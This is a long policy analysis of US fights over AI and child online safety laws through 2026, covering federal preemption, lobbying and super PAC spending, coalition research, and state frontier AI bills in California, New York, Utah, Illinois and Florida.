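The first step goes too far, because a company can comply with many rules without retraining anything, for example by refusing accounts to children or filtering a chatbot's answers. A judge might also read "targeting" to mean that a law must aim at development, not merely affect it. The third step is the strongest, since it holds however the courts would eventually rule. It raises the same worry that critics have about KOSA, that a vague standard leads to cautious behaviour, except that here the state would be the cautious party.

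Other critics wanted additions to the draft. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference objected that it omitted civil rights and would leave people exposed to "data-driven discrimination," according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Adding civil rights protections would lose the sponsors many Republicans, and tougher duties on developers would lose them more of the industry. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to do anything about AI before the midterms beyond a weak measure on electricity costs.

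### What the opponents could enact

In their letter, the 130 groups said Congress should set strong federal minimum standards, let states add to them, and override state laws only if it offered much stronger protection "on each area it would erase." Groups opposing a bill can easily agree on that condition, but a bill that met it would be nearly impossible to pass. The signers' areas include child safety, hiring, music, rents and weapons, so a bill that satisfied all of them would be enormous, and each added subject would bring in opponents who had ignored the others.

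There is more common ground than that implies. The signers thought the draft's transparency rules for the largest developers were worth passing on their own. In the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), Paxton said she would like a limited federal law on national security and interstate commerce, with other matters left to the states. Both might accept a bill that required frontier developers to disclose their safety plans without overriding state laws. But the companies and officials who most want a federal AI law want it in order to override the states. Without preemption, the bill would lose its richest supporters and perhaps the president's signature.

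More surprisingly, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president in May 2026 to have powerful AI models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 130 groups' complaint that the draft would not "keep a dangerous product off the market" suggests a similar aim. The populists thus have a proposal of their own, which is stricter than anything in the draft and stricter than what the White House would accept, since even officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval.

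The difficulty is who would approve models. Trump's appointees would do it until January 2029, and Trump has already ordered the government to treat some rules against discrimination as a cause of false answers from AI models. Civil rights groups could expect those officials to reject a model for being too careful about race, and Bannon's allies would expect the next Democratic administration to reject one for not being careful enough. The two groups would repeat their argument over KOSA's duty of care, this time about whether a model could be released at all.

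Blackburn has been the clearest about her terms. On the night she abandoned the deal, she said that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She objected more to the order of events than to preemption itself. In June 2026, the White House came close to meeting her terms when it offered KOSA and other online safety measures in return for blocking state AI laws. The ACLU and the EFF sided with her against the ban in 2025, but they oppose both KOSA and blocking state AI laws.

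## Whether outside groups were decisive: money, attribution and measured success

Most accounts of how an outside group defeated a bill come from people with a reason to exaggerate. Steve Bannon looks more powerful if his callers stopped the federal ban on state AI laws. Groups also use their victories to raise money. The gun rights site Rally for Our Rights ended its account of the fight over Colorado's 2025 social media bill by offering a sticker to anyone who donated $10.

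A group is decisive if the result would have been different without it, which is hard to establish even with honest witnesses. The Colorado sponsors had 46 House votes and could lose only two for the override to succeed. Nobody knows how many votes they lost to each influence. If they had lost nine over the weekend, four because of the gun group, three because of the governor and two because of liberal groups, none of the three would have been decisive, because the override would still have failed if any one of them had been absent. If they had lost only three votes, one to each, all three would have been decisive, because keeping any one of those votes would have saved the override.

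### Did Meta pay for the gun campaign?

The parents who worked for the Colorado bill blamed its failure on Rocky Mountain Gun Owners' late burst of texts and emails. Several people told The Guardian in June 2025 that the group could not have afforded to send them. Dawn Reinfeld, who runs a youth-rights nonprofit, said the group had been short of money for years and then "all of a sudden they had tons of money." Representative Andy Boesenecker thought the opposition looked "very well funded at the end." Neither claimed to have seen a payment or to know who made one.

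The next day, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, made the accusation against Meta explicit in a press release, *Did Meta Give Cash to a Colorado Right-Wing Gun-Rights Group* (2025). The headline was a question, but the group's director, Sacha Haworth, stated as fact that "Meta pours cash into a zombie front group." She offered no payment record or witness. The release also called the gun group "defunct" and said it had been bankrupt for four years, which went well beyond what Reinfeld had said.

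The group did have money troubles, and its director discussed going broke in 2023 in a Westword interview, *Rocky Mountain Gun Owners Director Talks Strategy*. But it was still active. Earlier in 2025 it had attacked Senator Lindsey Daugherty over a bill to ban assault weapons, posting a picture of her with "traitor" stamped on her forehead.

Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* shows that the gun group registered against the social media bill on 1 March, eight weeks before the weekend in question, which contradicts part of the story about a sudden appearance. Meta registered to seek amendments on 30 January and never changed its position. TikTok switched from seeking amendments to opposition on 11 April, and Google began to do the same on 24 April, the day of the veto. So two of the companies that wanted to kill the bill were willing to oppose it publicly. Meta's filing doesn't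 rule out quieter opposition, and Daugherty told Klamann and Coltrain that Meta had lobbied against the bill that weekend, but lobbying legislators is very different from paying a gun group.

The gun group did not respond to The Guardian's questions, which doesn't show whether it had outside funding. Its texts are weaker evidence that it needed outside money than they may seem, because bulk political texts usually cost a few cents each. Texting 200,000 people, the number of members the group claims, might cost $5,000 to $10,000. Texting every registered Republican in the state would cost several times that, which a struggling group could still raise from a few angry donors. Ready Colorado, a right-leaning group that favoured the bill, also ran a mass text campaign for the override, according to Rally for Our Rights.

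The late effort also has an innocent explanation. After the veto, the group had far fewer House members to win over, so it made sense to spend its limited money then. Meta may still have helped, but so far that is only a suspicion.

### Lobbyists who carry other people's arguments

The evidence about the Kids Online Safety Act is better, and it concerns arguments more than money. Amazon, Google and Meta pressed House leaders to stop the bill in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill* (2024). One of the most active lobbyists was Matt Bravo, who represented Google and NetChoice and had previously run floor operations for Steve Scalise, the House majority leader. Two congressional aides had seen a memo in which Bravo warned conservatives that platforms would censor anti-abortion material under the bill.

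Before a House committee voted that September, Republican technology lobbyists circulated a memo calling the bill a "wolf in sheep's clothing for the pro-life movement." Democratic technology lobbyists shared a letter warning that the government could force companies to take down pro-LGBTQ content. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group that supported the bill, accused technology companies of playing both sides.

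The lobbying fits Schattschneider's idea that the losing side tries to enlarge the fight, since the bill had just passed the Senate with only three votes against it. But gay rights groups had written to Senate leaders about their fears in 2022, almost two years before these memos, so the lobbyists didn't invent those fears. On the right, it is less clear whether the fears came before the lobbying, because Students for Life Action announced its opposition in the summer of 2024, when Bravo had already been lobbying for months.

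Bloomberg also found that Scalise had raised $198,000 from the political action committees of Amazon, Google and Meta since 2011, and that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee, had received more than $88,500 from those companies and a trade group since 2015. That is roughly $15,000 a year for Scalise and $10,000 for Pallone, a small share of what either man raises. Pallone's spokesman denied that the money had affected his position, and Pallone later negotiated the House compromise in 2026.

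Scalise won a change to the text that limited the duty of care to material promoting "inherently dangerous acts" likely to cause serious harm. An anti-abortion post would rarely fit that description, yet he still objected to any duty of care and to letting the FTC enforce the law. Censorship of conservatives was therefore probably not his only concern, and the companies shared his remaining objections.

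In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, citing three people familiar with the funding, that Meta was also helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups campaigning for child safety. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* quotes the report. The alliance wants app stores to check users' ages, which would put the duty on Apple and Google instead of Meta. In a 2025 opinion piece for the Deseret News, one writer described nearly supporting the alliance before finding out who was funding it.

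This allegation is better supported than the Colorado one, which has no source with knowledge of a payment. That doesn't mean the member groups were hired. Conservative groups had many reasons of their own to want age checks, and Meta may have found people who already agreed with it, just as Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists already wanted the same law.

### National money behind state AI bills

Supporters of technology safety laws use the same methods. Two national nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, worked on AI safety bills in three Republican states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). In Utah they registered lobbyists in the months before Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced his bill. Days before he introduced it, Encode AI gave his campaign $10,000. It also paid for a poll that found broad support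 for the bill, then quoted the poll in mass texts urging Utahns to call their representatives.

In Tennessee the two groups ran an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety from Washington and San Francisco, and publicised another poll they had commissioned. In Nebraska they hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. The Examiner, a conservative outlet, stressed that Encode AI has received money from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and that the Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors.

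Encode AI replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said that the public supports AI safeguards and that many legislators approach it first. That is plausible for Fiefia, since the lobbying in Utah started well before the donation. The donation could have rewarded a sponsor or made him more willing, but it can't have started the bill. A legislator who receives hundreds of similar texts still can't tell how many senders would have written without a prompt.

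These groups are campaigners with a settled view, not local movements, and they pay to look more local than they are. Opponents in a Republican state can use that against them, as the Examiner did. As far as the records show, the groups are not fronts for an AI company.

### Telling a real group from a hired one

A legislator or reporter can check the group's prior record, the timing of its campaign, who paid, and whether its members act on their own.

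A group's prior record is usually the most useful test of whether it is genuine, because a record is hard to fake. Rocky Mountain Gun Owners has fought gun bills since 1996, and Encode AI was founded in 2020 to campaign on AI. Tennesseans for AI Safety has no such history, though its parent organizations do. The test fails when a genuine group takes up a new cause for money. A gun group that opposed a bill with no gun clause would deserve more suspicion than one that opposed a bill defining a firearm.

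Groups often wait to act until a small effort can change the result, so late action is weak evidence of company influence. The Guardian's sources found it suspicious that the Colorado gun group acted later than usual. Stronger evidence would be a group changing its position shortly after a donation, or repeating a company's objections to clauses its members have no reason to care about. Most of the gun group's complaints concerned guns and surveillance. It didn't campaign about a provision NetChoice disliked, the yearly reports on minors' use of platforms.

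Disclosure records rarely settle whether outside groups were decisive. Colorado's register lists lobbyists, clients and positions, but it doesn't show who gave money to the clients. In an earlier fight over a law that lets courts take guns from dangerous people, the same gun group campaigned to recall a state representative. KUNC found that state records would not show how the money on the gun rights side was spent, though they did show donations from two large gun control groups on the other side. Missing records therefore don't prove or disprove that a group had outside money behind it.

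Members acting unprompted are the strongest evidence that a group is real, but also the hardest to see from outside. Rally for Our Rights, a separate organisation, wrote its own alert about the Colorado bill and described its readers calling legislators. This suggests that the anger Rocky Mountain Gun Owners stirred up was real, though Rally for Our Rights is hardly a neutral source. A reporter can get better evidence by phoning some of the people who sent messages and asking how they heard of the bill. A hired campaign tends to produce identical letters from people who can't say what the bill does.

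By these tests, the Colorado gun group was a real outside group. Someone else may have paid for some of its texts. That would matter for judging Meta's conduct, but less for predicting the next fight, because the group would have objected to the same clause anyway.

### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

AI companies also spend openly, through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has significant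 industry backing, from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future didn't obviously gain an ally. Fortune (2026) concluded that by late June AI companies had got "very little in return" from 35 elections, though one industry figure it quoted thought it was too early to judge.

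The general election went worse. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. Democrats did well everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much the AI money affected the results. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

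The main purpose of such spending may be to frighten legislators who aren't on the ballot, and election results don't measure that either. A state representative who watched Leading the Future spend more than $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, so it can make the same threat again.

New money has also been going to groups that oppose Leading the Future. In June, two Democratic operatives set up Guardrails Alliance to counter it, with union members and AI safety researchers among the new group's backers, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Public First Action announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress.

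### How to win 91 percent of the time

By midsummer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. That record may overstate the group's influence because of which races it chose to enter.

Molly White's *Election results*, part of her tracker of technology money in politics, counts AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together. In the 88 seats where they spent money on primaries, they got the result they wanted in 80, or 91 percent. Weighted by spending, the figure was 72 percent, because they had spent heavily on some of the losses. They did worse in November's competitive races. The morning after the election, with twelve of those races called, the side they supported had lost nine (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). White (2026),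 in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, described the groups as undefeated in races they were always going to win. Most of the money in the competitive races probably came from the cryptocurrency industry, since AI groups had concentrated on primaries and safe seats.

The record of unexpected coalitions is skewed in a similar way, though nobody has to choose the easy cases on purpose. Reporters write about a gun group and the ACLU opposing the same popular bill when the bill fails, but when it passes, they write about its passage. Both outcomes happened to one Colorado bill. Before Governor Polis vetoed it, the Colorado Sun noted that groups as different as Rocky Mountain Gun Owners and the ACLU had registered against it, and that some of the most conservative and most progressive House members had voted no. The House still passed it by 28 votes. If Polis had signed it, few people would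 remember that the two groups had been on the same side.

Suppose an unexpected coalition opposes 40 technology safety bills and stops half of them. If reporters cover 80 percent of its victories but only 10 percent of its defeats, they will report 16 victories and 2 defeats. Judged by that coverage, the coalition would appear to succeed about 89 percent of the time, when its actual success rate is 50 percent.

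| Group of bills | Bills | Bills that failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed by an unexpected coalition | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| The same bills, counting only those reporters covered | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| Opposed only by the usual opponents | 160 | 72 | 45% |

In the full count, such coalitions win half the time, though someone who reads the news would think they win nine times in ten. Bills without such a coalition failed almost as often. On these numbers, the coalitions made a difference of at most five percentage points, although the famous cases seem to show a difference of 44.

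Even the full count could mislead. Groups with limited money may join fights they already expect to win, which would make them look more effective than they are. Or the losing side may call them in, as Schattschneider expected, and then a 50 percent record might be impressive. Comparing failure rates can't distinguish these possibilities without some measure of how likely each bill was to pass before the group got involved.

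### Studies that count the losers

The best-known attempt to avoid this problem is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues. It came from the same project as the counts of 98 federal disputes by Hojnacki and colleagues. The researchers drew lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the busiest, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. They then followed these issues from 1999 to 2002. Because of the random draw, the sample included disputes that no reporter had noticed.

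About 60 percent of the campaigns to change policy in the study failed. Each side's resources, such as money, staff and campaign contributions, explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Money may still matter. Existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying, so wealthy interests often need only to defend it, and rich and poor groups frequently end up on the same side, which makes the effect of money harder to measure. The study also couldn't observe issues that money had kept off the agenda, and it predates super PACs.

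If most attempts to change federal policy fail, a sponsor needs little explanation for a bill's failure, and an outside group that gets involved shortly beforehand will often get credit for an outcome that was likely anyway.

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2020) examined whether mixed coalitions do better than uniform ones, using records of which groups had publicly supported thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different kinds of interest. Bills whose supporters gave more campaign money had no comparable advantage. One explanation is that committee chairs with little time take varied support as a sign that a bill can pass. But sponsors with a good bill may also find it easier to collect varied supporters, in which case the variety is partly a result of the bill's prospects. The study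 is about getting a bill started, so it provides little evidence about blocking one.

Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019) studied lobbying on 50 policy issues in five European countries, including Germany and Britain. Coalitions that mixed business with other kinds of groups had an advantage on issues that drew a lot of attention, while uniform coalitions did better on issues that drew little. A mixed coalition can show politicians that support is broad, which matters more when voters are watching, but its members also have to work to agree with one another. If this holds in the United States, the mixed coalition against California's 3D printer bill would have been most useful while the bill was in the news. It would be less useful now that the matter has gone to a technical standards committee, where a few printer engineers might have more influence.

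Varied membership also seems to help coalitions influence agencies, which write many of the rules that matter. Dwidar (2022), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, compared what coalitions asked for in public comments with what federal agencies did, and found that coalitions with more varied memberships had more influence. Each coalition in the study was a set of groups that signed the same comment. The Colorado gun group and the ACLU never signed anything like that together, so the finding doesn't carry over to them. It applies better to the 130 organisations that signed one letter against the Great American AI Act.

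Research on AI lobbying is at an earlier stage. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how the industry tries to shape regulation. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues get attention, and 13 described direct advocacy. These are informed opinions about methods and can't show how often the methods work.

A study of outside groups' success could start with the more than a thousand AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, including the many that died without a hearing, and record who registered on each bill, when, and what happened to it. Colorado's register of lobbyists would make this fairly easy there, but it leaves out volunteers who spend a weekend phoning their representatives. The study would therefore tend to miss outside groups when they are most likely to affect the outcome.

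## State frontier AI bills: broad support and the executive veto

It is easier to tell who decided the outcome of state frontier AI bills than of Colorado's social media bill. Legislators in California, New York and Utah have written frontier AI bills, some of them backed by actors, unions, women's groups and parents. The bills won easily whenever legislators voted on them. But California's governor vetoed the first one, New York's governor made legislators weaken theirs, and the White House helped stop Utah's.

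All the bills set the same threshold for a model's size, 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations, such as additions). Each bill also has a cost or revenue test so that its main duties fall only on big companies.

| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Largest penalty for a first violation | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training | Senate 32 to 1, Assembly 49 to 15 | Vetoed |
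| California SB 53 (2025) | Over 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million | Senate 37 to 0, on an earlier version | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | First the same as SB 1047, then the same as SB 53 | $10 million, later cut to $1 million | Passed both chambers | Signed on condition that legislators amend it |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | At least 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million | House committee 8 to 0 | Never reached a final House vote |

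### SB 1047 and the first veto

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 1047 with the backing of three advocacy groups, among them the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, now called Encode. The bill addressed "critical harm," which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

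Before training a large model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), and companies that rent out computing power would have had to ask whether a customer meant to train such a model. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

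SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which supports women running for office, urged Newsom to sign the bill. The Verge published their letters in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). More than 120 actors and producers signed another letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also counted labour organisations and some technology companies among the supporters.

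Nothing in SB 1047 protected actors from digital copies or gave unions a say over jobs, so no specific clause drew these groups in. The Verge nonetheless thought the actors' support was more than a convenient alliance, and the union's president and a dozen board members signed its letter, which supports that view. But a governor risks little by disappointing a group with nothing at stake in a bill's details. With the digital replica bills already signed, the union had the laws its members needed most.

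Most opponents came from the industry, including OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also lists individual researchers, the R Street Institute and the AI Alliance, which called the requirements technically infeasible. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, criticised the bill, while Elon Musk supported it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

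The strongest objection came from people who work on open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled, and that the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do. This addressed the shutdown objection, but the June 2024 text also required reasonable safeguards against harm from many altered copies, which is a much harder duty for a developer that gives its model away.

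In July, Anthropic wrote to Wiener that it couldn't support the bill without changes to its "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome" rules. Wiener weakened the bill in August, largely to improve its chances with legislators and Newsom, he told KQED, a public broadcaster. He dropped a proposed state division that would have overseen developers day to day but kept a board to supervise frontier models. The Assembly then passed the bill with 49 votes, eight more than it needed but five fewer than needed to override a veto.

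Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security," since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law "may well be warranted."

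### What Wiener gave up for a signature

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to advise him on frontier models. Its leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener based Senate Bill 53 on the report, so the governor's advisers had largely set the bill's terms before it reached him.

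Most of what would have constrained a developer was missing from SB 53:

- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk
- the duty to be able to shut a model down
- independent audits
- the checks by companies that rent out computing power
- the state board, which could have changed which models the law covered
- penalties that rose with the cost of training

Under SB 53, a large developer must instead publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a serious incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report them. Companies must take the precautions they promise, but a vague plan commits them to little.

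Wiener made more concessions late in the session (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He dropped a plan to bring back audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The changes also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and let companies send assessments of models they use internally to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

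These changes divided the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had opposed SB 1047, now said they would drop their opposition if Wiener made further changes. OpenAI was not among the opponents the committee named. The Chamber of Progress remained opposed, joined by the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The committee warned that some groups might not have taken the latest amendments into account, so the final opposition may have been smaller than its list suggests.

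Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The objection he had made a year earlier could also be made to its threshold, which covers only models above a certain size and takes no account of where people use them. SB 53 does require the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Newsom could also argue that a crude threshold matters less when companies must publish a plan than when they might be liable for a disaster. But that would imply that he objected mainly to the earlier bill's duties, which Wiener removed.

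Unions also backed SB 53, and this time they got a small benefit, three of the 14 seats on a panel that will plan a public computing cluster for researchers. It is hard to show that any group's support changed the result. The Senate had passed an earlier version with no votes against it, so no single group could have been decisive in that vote.

### New York's governor edits a bill after it passes

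New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, later the main target of Leading the Future, helped write it. After losing in the legislature, the industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, who proposed scaling the bill back, according to Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

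Governor Hochul could get changes to New York's frontier AI bill without vetoing it, because the state's governors often sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the next year. She did this in December 2025, just after Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

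New York's original RAISE Act, like SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The amended law adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The original maximums match what SB 1047 would have imposed for a model that cost exactly $100 million.

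Hochul drew on California's law but added requirements on incidents and on disclosing who owns a developer (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). New York's law also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A future New York governor could try to make the law stricter through this office, whereas California's legislators would have to pass another bill.

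Conditional signing gives a governor more influence than a veto, because legislators who refuse the changes risk losing the whole bill. It also saves opponents effort. Colorado's gun group had to lobby a whole chamber, whereas technology companies in New York had to persuade only the governor, who had to consider the state's economy as well as its legislators. Unions and parents can lobby a governor too, but a governor can more easily give them something else instead, as Newsom did with the actors.

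### Utah: a Republican bill and a one-sentence memo

Doug Fiefia, who once worked in sales at Google, introduced Utah's House Bill 286 in January 2026. It closely followed California's SB 53 but was stricter in places. For example, developers would have had to report any theft of a frontier model, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), would have set penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

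The main addition was a requirement that a large developer publish a child protection plan, alongside its plan for catastrophes, if its chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The developer would also have had to report cases in which the chatbot did something to a minor that would count as intentional or reckless harm if a human had done it. Fiefia told the House that a teenager had learned from a chatbot how to end his life after the company ignored its own safety protocols to beat a competitor. His bill would have let the state fine a company for breaking its published plan.

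This part of the bill attracted supporters that SB 1047 never had. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list six organisations that spoke for it on 27 January, all concerned with children or parents, including Utah Parents United, Smartphone Free Childhood US and the Child First Policy Center. No church or union is on the list. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and a director of the Secure AI Project helped Fiefia present the bill. TechNet and the Abundance Institute, which favours lighter regulation, spoke against it. The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, with Fiefia voting in favour and two members absent.

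On 5 February the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it while keeping it on the calendar. A week later the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the state Senate, where the bill would have gone next. The administration said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable," but gave no legal argument and asked for no amendment. Fiefia's bill was still circled when the session ended in March. It never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died there.

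The memo can't have caused the first delay, because the House had set the bill aside before the memo arrived. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reverses the two events, but PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), dates the motion to set the bill aside to 5 February. The White House may still have caused that delay. Axios reported on 15 February that officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, and a source said that nothing he changed would satisfy them. The memo probably mattered most afterwards, by making Republican leaders unwilling to bring the bill back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center thought it had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it."

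House Speaker Mike Schultz had doubts about the bill, saying he understood the objection to a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). That describes the bill poorly, because it put duties only on developers and exempted lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Republican leaders in Utah had a better argument. They objected to states regulating how companies develop AI, and a plan for handling dangerous models inside a company is hard to separate from development.

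Schultz promised to move ahead with another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, which would require chatbots to remind minors every hour that they aren't talking to a person. The bill passed the House that month. It gave the leaders a way to help parents without defying the White House, and it could have split the parents' groups from people worried about catastrophes. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents whose children died after online harm, still asked state leaders to move HB 286 forward, calling it "the bare minimum."

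Fifty Republican state legislators then wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by the pressure on Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Campaigners in Utah put up billboards attacking David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, but neither the letter nor the billboards revived the bill. Groups that can persuade a legislator to support a bill have much less influence over one who fears the president, especially when party leaders can drop the bill without anyone having to vote against it.

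Utah Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, never had to choose between HB 286 and President Trump. Mintz (2026) noted while the bill was pending that Cox had argued for leaving AI regulation to the states. By September, he was asking Congress for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, which were both central to HB 286. Trump had called worries about AI a "HOAX," according to *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026).

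Defying the White House did not obviously hurt Fiefia. In the Republican primary on 23 June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 7,038 votes to 3,088 (69.5 percent to 30.5), according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). The result is weak evidence that voters cared about his bill. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026), McCay blamed high prices and a national mood against incumbents. KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026) reported that anger over a planned data centre also helped defeat the president of the state Senate on the same day. But other Republicans can now see that a legislator survived a fight with the administration over AI, and Fiefia will be in the Senate in 2027.

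### Where the White House could and couldn't reach

The administration had far less effect in Illinois. In 2026, legislators there sent Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, a frontier AI bill that built on the California and New York laws and added a requirement for independent audits, which Wiener had given up. The bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes. Asked about Trump's threats, its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said "we're pretty independent" (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*).

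In Florida, the governor wanted an AI bill and the House blocked it, the reverse of what happened in California. Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an "AI Bill of Rights" that was mainly about consumers. It would have given parents control over children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to disclose when a customer was talking to AI. The state Senate passed it, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up because he agreed with Trump that the federal government should regulate AI. The bill failed even though it included parental controls and the White House had promised not to target state laws that protect children.

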